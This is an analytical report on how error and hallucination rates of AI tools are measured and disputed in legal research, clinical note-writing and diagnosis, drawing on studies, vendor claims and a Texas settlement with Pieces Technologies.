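Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked each tool 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Seventy concerned law that varies between courts or had recently changed, and 30 were about simple facts, such as the year of a decision. The other 22 rested on a false premise, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

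The researchers took 40 questions unchanged from existing question banks and wrote or adapted the rest. They made the questions hard on purpose, partly because lawyers most need research on hard questions and partly to test the vendors' advertising. They registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong.

They classed a response as a hallucination if it made even one false statement, whether or not that statement mattered to the answer, or if it cited a source that did not support the claim. Refusals, and correct answers without citations, counted as "incomplete" rather than as errors. A correct answer that left something out still counted as correct, so omissions did not add to the error rate.

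| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

GPT-4, which the researchers included for comparison, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. It had no legal database to search, and the researchers told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably raised its rate.

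Few of the examples that Magesh and colleagues describe resemble the fake cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. Westlaw's tool reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do on a question of federal law. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by a different judge. Because the case was real, the answer was arguably consistent with the "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" that LexisNexis had advertised.

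### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, so the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a collection of how-to guides and checklists. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported that critics called this comparing apples with oranges. Emily Colbert, who manages the product, wrote in Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* that the company had designed it to decline questions outside its guides. That would explain most of the 62% of responses that were incomplete. LexisNexis nevertheless promoted the result in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), with a headline that put its tool's accuracy at "more than three times" its rival's.

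Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, though the two sides disagree about whether this happened just before or just after publication. In late May, Magesh and colleagues ran the same questions through it, using the same definition of hallucination. They rechecked every response they had labelled a hallucination, but the recheck changed almost nothing. Colbert had been confident that the Westlaw tool would do well, but it hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of the product the researchers had tested first.

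Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, replied for Thomson Reuters in June that the company's own tests showed accuracy of approximately 90% "based on how our customers use it". Those tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each result, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford set included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

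The test's strange questions may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. The tools were most accurate on the strangest ones, those with false premises, so removing them would probably raise the measured error rate. Hallucinations were also common on general research questions. Chance is a poor explanation too, because with 202 questions the 95% confidence interval around Westlaw's 33% runs from roughly 27% to 40%.

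Strict marking could explain much of the remaining disagreement. A lawyer asked whether an answer is accurate might pass one that reaches the right conclusion but contains a stray false sentence, while the Stanford graders would have failed it. This is a guess, because Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions or marking guide.

It is unclear which Stanford figure to compare with Thomson Reuters' 90% accuracy figure. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared it with the 42% of responses that were accurate, a gap of 48 points. Guha, Zhang and colleagues, in *There is no free benchmark*, treated it as a 10% error rate and compared it with Stanford's 33%, a gap of 23 points. The right comparison depends on how Thomson Reuters scored refusals.

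Jeffrey Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, told LawNext that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate, but LexisNexis gave no figure. He also said that the researchers had used a broad definition of hallucination and that an upgrade in late April had addressed many of the problems.

Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions may not match what lawyers usually ask. They describe the study as a test of vendors' claims that the technique had eliminated hallucinations, not as an estimate of the error rate in everyday use. The study is strong evidence against those claims, but many people have since quoted its figures as if they were everyday error rates.

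Guha and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Stanford study, concluded in July 2026 that outsiders cannot explain the discrepancy without knowing how the company built its test. Someone could run both sets of questions through the same version of the tool and mark all the answers under both guides. That could show whether the rate depends mainly on the questions or on the marking, and so whether the dispute is about what lawyers really ask or about what counts as an error.

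### Lawyers and AI on the same questions

The Stanford study had no human baseline. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, supplied one in October 2025 with *VLAIR* (2025). Large American law firms contributed 200 research questions with reference answers. Four AI products answered the questions in July 2025: the specialist tools Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and ChatGPT with web search.

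A US law firm supplied lawyers experienced in research to answer the same questions as the AI tools. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI. Neither the lawyers nor the AI tools could ask follow-up questions. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

The markers gave up to three points for accuracy (50% of the overall score), three for source quality (40%) and two for presentation (10%). The AI products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, with ChatGPT at 80%, while the lawyers scored 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

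The lawyers' better-known figure of 69% is their overall score, and the AI products scored 74% to 78% overall. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* compares the AI products' accuracy with the lawyers' overall score, which makes the gap look a little wider than it was.

LLRX also infers that about one response in five contains an error, but the results do not show that. An answer earned two points out of three if it reached the right conclusion despite a minor factual error or omission. If the accuracy figure is the average share of points earned, as the marking guide implies, a tool could score 80% with 80 perfect answers and 20 worthless ones, or with 40 perfect answers and 60 with minor faults. The share of faulty answers could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

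The lawyers' score of 71% is also hard to convert into an error rate, because they lost many points for brevity. For example, on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations, the lawyers gave the general rule but said little about the exceptions, and scored 18%. The AI products explained the exceptions and scored 80% to 100%.

One question asked about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognized it as a securities question and scored 100%. Some of the AI products answered it as a real estate question, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%. Overall, the lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI products. A client who wants to avoid badly wrong answers might reasonably choose the lawyers despite their lower average.

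Vals tested neither of the products in the Stanford dispute. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex, another large research company, withdrew before publication, as Vals's terms allowed, so the published scores come only from companies that were willing to have them published. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

### Tests from 2026

Newer tests use longer tasks, and their results depend even more on the marking. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, updated in August 2026, AI models search case law and the web for up to three hours before answering. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and a checklist for each, usually about nine items, of what a correct answer must contain. An AI model marks the answers.

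Claude Opus 5 came first, earning 90.58% of the available points, but only 55.29% of its answers met every item on the checklist. Vals uses the lower figure as its main score because a mostly correct answer can look sound while omitting a critical point. That is sensible, but it means that omitting any required item counts as a failure, whereas the Stanford researchers did not count omissions as errors. The 55.29% therefore does not show that legal AI has got worse since 2024.

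Thomson Reuters now publishes results from its own benchmark. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, reported that the company's CoCounsel Legal product completed 50 complex tasks in under eight minutes each, compared with an estimated six hours for a lawyer. Experienced attorneys judged its work stronger than the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks and no stronger on the rest.

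A preference of this kind does not measure an error rate, because the preferred memo can still contain a false statement. The company's benchmark distinguishes fabricated authorities from real ones cited for the wrong point, but Alexander gave no rate for either. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,500 checklist scores and a similar number of preferences from practising attorneys on 30 legal tasks. They observe that people who build benchmarks rarely justify choosing one method over the other.

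### Six choices that change the rate

The tests differ in the unit they count, how they treat refusals, whether they count unsupported citations, the mix of questions they ask, how much their graders agree, and which version of the product they used. A made-up example shows how much the first three differences can matter.

Suppose a legal research tool receives 100 questions, declines 20 and answers the other 80 with ten statements each. Eight answers contain one false statement each. Another 12 contain only true statements, but each cites one case that does not support the point.

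| What counts as an error | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| False statements, as a share of all statements | 8 of 800 | 1% |
| Responses with a false statement or an unsupported citation, as a share of all responses | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| The same responses, as a share of questions the tool answered | 20 of 80 | 25% |

A contract that capped the tool's "error rate" at 5% without defining the term would invite a lawsuit, because the supplier could use the first calculation to show compliance and the customer could use either of the others to show a breach.

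The unit used to measure errors matters because longer answers have more room for error. In the Stanford study, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so some of Westlaw's higher hallucination rate per response probably comes from length. But Westlaw's rate was almost double, while its answers were only about 60% longer, so length is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

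Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI both hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, but when incomplete responses, such as refusals, are excluded, the rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI. The 17% figure is the better guide to how often a tool will mislead a firm that sends it every question. A lawyer who is already looking at an answer needs the rate that excludes incomplete responses. A refusal takes up some of the lawyer's time, but it is much less dangerous than a confident mistake.

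There is a good case for counting unsupported citations as errors, even when the legal statement is true. Alexander agrees with Magesh and colleagues that they can be more dangerous than invented cases. A vendor that counts only invented cases will report a much lower error rate.

The mix of questions can raise or lower the rate. Paxton AI announced accuracy above 94% on what it called the Stanford Hallucination Benchmark. Guha and colleagues explain that the task was to recognise whether one case had explicitly overruled another, and that very simple word-counting programs do it almost perfectly. In Vals AI's 2026 test, Claude Opus 5 gave complete answers to 77% of health law questions but only 41% of family law questions. The second figure is rough because the test had only 22 family law questions, but the overall average is still a poor guide for a divorce lawyer.

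Graders also disagree. In the Stanford study, a fourth grader marked 48 responses without seeing the first marks and gave 41 of them the same label. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77. That is good for legal work, though two careful graders would still label about one response in seven differently. These disagreements partly cancel out in an average, but a lawsuit may depend on a single answer.

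Finally, a rate applies only to the version of the product that was tested. In June 2026, UNC Law Library gave 17% to 33% as the rate for legal research tools, but those figures come from the Stanford study's tests of 2024 products. LexisNexis had replaced the tested version of its product by the time the first results appeared.

The newer products still make mistakes. In April 2026 a federal appeal court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). Neither one faulty brief nor the old percentages can show how often the newer products make mistakes.

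### Who should do the measuring

Courts and contracting parties need an error rate from a source both sides can trust, but each current source has a weakness. A vendor knows what its customers ask, but it also chooses the test questions and decides whether to publish the results. Thomson Reuters disclosed its 90% accuracy figure only after the Stanford researchers published a worse one. Academics are more independent, but their tests need the vendor's permission and a lot of labour. LexisNexis's terms prohibit automated access, so Magesh and colleagues pasted in their questions by hand. A commercial tester that lets companies withdraw tends to lose the weakest results.

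Guha and colleagues describe three models, each matched to a level of funding: government testing, industry consortia and academic grants. Their example of government testing is the face-recognition programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. They don't name a single best approach, which is fair as general advice, but government testing has a clear advantage for a rate that will carry legal weight because a vendor with poor results cannot quietly drop out. American blood laboratories already work under a similar rule.

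The hardest problem is whether to keep the test questions secret. If the tester publishes them, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and the scores will then mean little. If the tester keeps them secret, a lawyer whose client relies on or disputes the error rate cannot check whether the questions were fair. A tester could use new questions in each round and publish the old ones afterwards, along with the marking guide and the exact version of each product. This would be expensive, since lawyers would have to write and mark every round and revise the answers as the law changed.

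A law firm can test a tool without waiting for a national programme. Magesh and colleagues point out that, under bar guidance in California and New York, lawyers should understand the risks of the technology they use, and that no legal AI company had published the information they would need. A firm could fill some of that gap by running 100 questions from its past work through the current version of a tool and having two lawyers mark the answers separately. If ten were wrong, the firm could be 95% confident that the true rate was between about 5% and 18%. That is precise enough to distinguish Thomson Reuters' 10% from Stanford's 33%, though not to prove that serious errors are very rare.

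In a negligence case, a law firm's own test of a research tool could be better evidence than a national average, because it would cover the kind of work the firm does. It could also count against the firm if the result was poor and the firm then let its associates skip checking the tool's output.

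## AI-written clinical notes: severe errors, omissions and a claimed rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company over this rate, which he called "likely inaccurate".

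At least four major Texas hospitals were sending patients' data to Pieces in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's press release of September 18, 2024. Privacy World's *Texas attorney general settles with healthcare AI firm over false claims* (2024) reports that Pieces had also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or less than 1 in 100,000. The press release gave no competing rate, did not explain how investigators had tested the company's figure, and named no patient harmed by a false summary. The allegations concerned advertising, so the dispute was over the claimed error rate.

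### What Pieces agreed to

The two sides signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", in which Pieces denied any wrongdoing. Texas consumer protection law allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the agreement imposed none. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and explain more clearly how it describes their performance. It must also tell customers how to use the products and how they could cause harm, and make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on them. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general's office can end it after one year on request.

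As Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* describes them, these duties do not limit how often the software may be wrong. A company that honestly disclosed an error rate of 1 in 100 would apparently comply.

Pieces said the press release "dangerously misrepresents" the agreement, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*, and maintained that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The company has a point, since it admitted nothing and no court tested the evidence. It also said it was developing a risk classification system for AI hallucinations, which the industry lacked. That is fair too, but the lack of an agreed scale weakens the company's position. Each vendor can decide for itself which errors are severe, and a narrow enough definition will make almost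 any product look safe.

The press release also gives the advertised rate as "<1 per 100,000" without stating the unit. The unit was probably summaries, because Pieces Technologies said in an earlier announcement that it was "on track" for less than one severe hallucination in a million summaries. If the unit was sentences, and a summary had 20 of them, the rate would be up to one severe error per 5,000 summaries.

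### Proving a rate of 1 in 100,000

If reviewers read *n* randomly chosen summaries and the true rate of severe errors is *p*, the chance that they find none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. When they find none, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which that result would happen only 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that value is about 3/*n*.

Reviewers need 300,000 summaries with no severe errors to bring 3/*n* down to 1 in 100,000. If they find one severe error, they need about 474,000. A vendor that found no severe errors in 100,000 summaries would have shown only that the rate was below 3 in 100,000. Even if the true rate were double the advertised one, a sample of 100,000 would contain no severe errors about 14% of the time.

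The calculation assumes that the reviewers catch every severe error. If they catch only half, the bound doubles:

| Summaries read, no severe error found | Upper bound if reviewers catch all | Upper bound if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 23% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A catch rate of one half is realistic for some errors. In *CARE* (2026), a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews, clinicians checking AI summaries without help caught 50.4% of the omissions. When software marked suspicious passages, the share they found themselves rose to 60.3%. Reviewers catch some fabricated details more often. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an AI draft that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from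 the draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced one left it in.

Reading 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take one person about 12 years, and checking each one against a full hospital chart would take much longer. A vendor could instead count the errors that hospital staff report. Pieces had produced enough summaries to do this, more than 5.4 million by September 2024, and up to 54 of them could contain a severe hallucination without exceeding the advertised rate. But if staff noticed and reported only one severe error in ten, a reported rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean a true rate of 1 in 10,000.

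Published studies are far too small to support the claimed rate of 1 in 100,000. Stanford (2026) tested MedAgentBrief, which writes hospital discharge summaries, a task close to that of Pieces' software. Feedback on 100 summaries identified omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, but no severe harm. With no cases in 100 summaries, the upper bound on the rate of severe harm is 3%, which is 3,000 times the rate Pieces advertised.

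### Grading the severity of errors

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed attempts to grade errors in AI-written notes by severity. In each of 18 experiments, GPT-4 wrote notes for 25 consultations, and the researchers changed its instructions or the steps in the process between experiments. Most of the transcripts came from PriMock, a collection of mock British primary care consultations. Fifty doctors marked the notes, with two checking every sentence of each note against the transcript and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

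A sentence in the note counted as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. Only 43% of the hallucinations were pure inventions. Another 30% reversed something clinically relevant, such as recording that a patient did not have a symptom they had described. A clinically relevant sentence in the transcript counted as an omission if the note left it out. Either kind of error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and minor otherwise.

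| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 191 | 1,712 |
| Error rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Judged major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| All errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The per-note figures come from dividing the counts by the 450 notes. Omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations per note, although the two percentages make them look only a little over twice as common because the percentages have different denominators. Asgari and colleagues are right that a single hallucination is more likely to lead to harm than a single omission. But the notes contained more than three major omissions for every major hallucination, so a hospital that checked only for hallucinations would miss most of the major errors.

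Both rates pool good set-ups with bad ones, so neither describes a product that anyone would use. One experiment, in which the model listed facts from the transcript before writing the note, produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations. The best set-up produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. That is encouraging, but a sample this small is compatible with major omissions in up to 11% of notes. The researchers also picked this set-up after trying many others on similar material, so a fresh set of consultations would probably give a worse result. All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company in the same business.

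Asgari and colleagues then assessed the major errors with a method adapted from medical device standards, which combines the likelihood of an error with its consequences, from minor injury to multiple deaths. The lowest likelihood band covers everything below 1%, so one severe error per 200 notes would fall into the same band as one per 100,000, although the first rate is 500 times as high.

Graders need a written rubric to apply these scales consistently. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two AI models graded the importance of the same clinical details without a rubric and agreed barely more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18). A different pair of models, given a written rubric, reached 0.66. If graders agreed as little as the first pair did, any liability rule that gave severe errors extra weight would depend heavily on who did the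 grading.

Scales also differ on whether an error is less severe when it is easier to notice. Abridge, which sells software that writes clinical notes, treats an unsupported claim that affects care as most severe when it is subtle, such as a slightly wrong dose, and may rate an easily recognised error as less severe. This is sensible for a company deciding what to fix first. For comparing products, it is better to rate severity and visibility separately, because the harm an error could do if missed doesn't depend on who reads the note or how much time they have, but the chance of noticing it does.

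### AI scribes and clinicians' own notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note for the clinician to sign. How their notes compare with clinicians' own in studies depends a good deal on how researchers obtained the human notes.

In April 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration published a comparison of notes written by 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians from recordings of five standardised primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The gap was up to 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). Some of the recordings were difficult for the software to process.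 NEJM Clinician reports that two visits involved accents, one background noise and one face masks.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports an outpatient trial in which assessors scored 18 pairs of notes, each pair covering one appointment. Unlike in Reddy's study, the AI notes scored higher overall, averaging 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. They scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5) but clearly higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94). One likely reason for the different results is that the trial's clinicians wrote their notes as part of ordinary practice, whereas Reddy's wrote from a recording for a study. The trial is probably closer to the choice a busy clinic faces, though 18 pairs is a small sample.

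Both studies used versions of the PDQI-9 questionnaire, which measures a note's quality rather than counting its errors. A well-organised note can score highly even if it contains the wrong drug. The questionnaire can also be unreliable. In an earlier study, two raters scored 220 emergency department notes, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.07.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) counted errors directly in 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes produced from 142 consultations. Claude Opus 5 proposed thousands of possible errors. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then reviewed each important one, with instructions to reject it if they defensibly could, and a third model settled disagreements. Of the 5,898 possible errors reviewed this way, 618 were upheld, and 31.3% of notes contained at least one of them. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors,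 and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

Fox and colleagues then repeated the review on 115 of the notes with one change, telling the reviewing model to keep any issue a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A hospital could truthfully advertise either number, so a scribe's error rate means little without the review instructions that produced it.

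The census had no human baseline. Fox and colleagues cite one from a vendor study by Palm and colleagues (2025), which found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues checked 98 reference notes by clinicians against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, averaging 10.7 per note in the PriMock collection and 7.1 in the other. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study using PriMock that counted about one error and four omissions per human-written note, so human error rates evidently depend on the counting method too.

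Asgari and colleagues used that earlier count when they reported that their best set-ups had fewer major errors than human notes. The count included errors of every severity, so comparing it with only the AI's major errors favors the AI. One of those set-ups produced 84 omissions in 25 notes, including minor ones, or 3.4 per note compared with 4 per human note. Clinicians also wrote notes for the study from the same kind of transcripts, and these contained slightly more hallucinations than the AI's notes but fewer omissions.

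In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British GPs who use AI scribes, 44% reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant.

### An invented allergy and a missing one

Leaving a real allergy out of a clinical note is normally more dangerous than inventing one. If a patient tells a doctor about a severe reaction to penicillin and the note omits it, a later prescriber may give the patient penicillin, and the reaction could be fatal. If the note instead invents a penicillin allergy, the later prescriber chooses another antibiotic, which will usually work.

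*One note in three* describes a consultation in which a patient with chest pain was asked about allergies and the answer was inaudible on the recording. The AI scribe wrote that the patient was allergic to aspirin. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, and a doctor who trusted the note might have withheld it. The reviewers gave this error their highest severity grade.

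A scribe can also leave out a patient's allergy or write that the patient has none. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a study of simulated medication histories, the AI recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known". This factual error is probably worse than an omission, because a careful prescriber who sees a blank line will ask the patient, but one who reads "nil known" may not.

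An invented allergy should be easier to notice than a missing one. The doctor who signs the note can compare the entry with the conversation, and the patient may contradict it the next time someone reads it out. When an allergy is missing, nothing on the page prompts anyone to check.

Software detects omissions less reliably than added or altered text. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues gave AI checkers pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. When the error was added or altered text, the checkers scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs. When it was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers got better results by having the software list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note, but even the more sensitive of their two methods caught only 36.9% of notes with an omission.

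The evidence about doctors is less clear. Fox and colleagues cite a separate planted-error study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. A doctor who was in the room can remember what the patient said, which may make up for the missing text. A night doctor reading the note a week later has no such memory and could not detect either type of error from the note alone.

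The Pieces figure was an advertised *hallucination* rate, which normally excludes omissions. Even if the number was correct, it would not have covered a summary that left out a penicillin allergy. The Stanford test had a milder example, the one summary that a physician rated as likely to cause moderate harm. It mentioned a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the oral drug to prevent an unrelated problem. Independent reviewers later judged that the summary posed no risk.

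According to *One note in three*, NHS England's guidance requires organisations that adopt AI scribes to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions and to audit their own notes, but provides no standard way to calculate the rate. Regulators in Great Britain do not treat a scribe that only summarises consultations as a medical device, on the understanding that a clinician reviews every note.

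That review may weaken as the software improves. Delegates at a workshop run by the British medicines regulator described clinicians checking less as a product proves reliable. Suppose one scribe makes a severe error in 1 note in 1,000 and its wary users catch 90% of these errors, leaving a severe error in 1 note in 10,000. A second scribe that errs half as often, but whose trusting users catch only half of its errors, would leave one in 1 note in 4,000. Its supplier could truthfully advertise the lower error rate, although patients would face two and a half times the risk of a severe error in their records.

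## Diagnosis: comparing AI with physicians

In October 2026 Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. The study appeared in *Science*, and Microsoft AI announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

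A misdiagnosis is a factual error. The AI misdiagnosed 17% of the hard cases, compared with 64% for physicians, and 20% of the emergency cases, compared with 53% for physicians. Few comparisons with a human baseline favour AI so strongly. A gap that wide also reverses the usual legal question, because a patient might claim that the doctor was careless to work without the tool.

### How the simulated cases worked

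*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. The researchers, all at Microsoft, took 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* since 2017 and turned each into an interactive exercise. The human or AI being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order specific tests, or commit to one final diagnosis.

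A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and releases a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result. In pilot runs it answered "not available" instead, and players could infer that they were on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

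A second model marks the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, meaning the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the published diagnosis. When physicians independently marked 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the second model on five, and in four of those they thought its mark was too strict. Lenient marking is therefore unlikely to explain the AI's score.

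MAI-DxO uses one language model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible illnesses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks the panel's work for consistency.

The physicians' scores depended heavily on whether they could look things up. For the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 generalists, who were right 20% of the time. They were barred from using search engines or AI, partly because the original articles are online. In the 2026 study, physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and web search, according to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). The AI was nearly four times as accurate as the physicians without references and a little over twice as accurate as those with them.

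According to the same report, TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer is supposed to refer the patient rather than diagnose the cancer. Nori and colleagues raise the same point and ask whether AI should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital. The emergency cases are a fairer test of generalists, and the physicians did better on them than on the hard cases, while the AI did slightly worse.

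### What ordinary practice looks like

According to Antera News (2025), the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality has estimated that emergency rooms misdiagnose 7.4 million people a year, and that 1 in 350 emergency patients dies or is permanently disabled as a result. Americans make roughly 130 million emergency visits a year, so these estimates imply that physicians are wrong on about 6% of them and that about one misdiagnosis in 20 causes death or permanent disability. The 6% rate is not far from the 3% to 4% that Berlin gave for radiologists' everyday work.

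The results of a study of real emergency patients fall between these figures and Microsoft's. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI reasoning model the details of patients the hospital had already treated. They graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

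| Cases | AI wrong | Physicians wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard published cases, simulated | 17% | 64% |
| Emergency cases, simulated | 20% | 53% |
| Records of real emergency patients | 33% | 45% |
| All US emergency visits (estimate) | not measured | about 6% |

As with the radiologists' films, the mix of cases explains much of why physicians' error rate is nine times higher in simulation than at work, because most emergency patients have something easy to recognise. Estimates for ordinary practice also miss undiscovered errors. Comparing the AI's 20% with the physicians' 6% would make the AI look three times worse than a doctor, which would be as misleading as applying the 83% to a walk-in clinic.

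The hard cases also included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people who visit a clinic are seriously ill. Two systems each identify 8 of the 10, but the first also wrongly diagnoses a serious illness in 2% of the remaining 990 people (about 20) and the second in 20% (198). A test with only sick patients would give both systems the same score.

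Simulated patients are also easier to interview than real ones. In one case, a man hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. When MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer, the simulated patient admitted drinking it, and the system confirmed the poisoning at an estimated cost of $795. A real patient might have denied it. But physicians working through a text chat lose the advantage of seeing how ill the patient looks.

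Accuracy scores also leave out the cost and risk of unnecessary tests. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, was right on 79% of the hard cases in the 2025 version, but at a cost of $7,850 per case, compared with $2,963 for physicians. MAI-DxO could match that accuracy for about $2,400. But Cheng (2026) reports in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* that, over 200 cases, the tests and referrals language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians chose.

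Nobody has yet shown that MAI-DxO improves patients' health. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show how the system affects patient outcomes. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess on a study with real patients.

### NOHARM: advice that leaves something out

Diagnosis is only part of a doctor's job. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measured how much harm AI advice could do if a physician followed it as a complete plan. The latest version covers systems tested between April and June 2026.

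The researchers started from 4,356 written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. They chose 100, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered the details to protect the patients. Specialists also approved ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history, bringing the total to 1,100 cases.

The researchers then compiled 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in these cases, some sensible and some dangerous. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Failing to recommend an action rated 7 or more was an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less was an error of commission. An error was severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating. AI models marked the answers, and they agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other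 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 against 0.78).

Twenty language models and four specialist tools that search medical sources made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The specialist tools had the lowest rates. Even the worst system was safer than doing nothing, which would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

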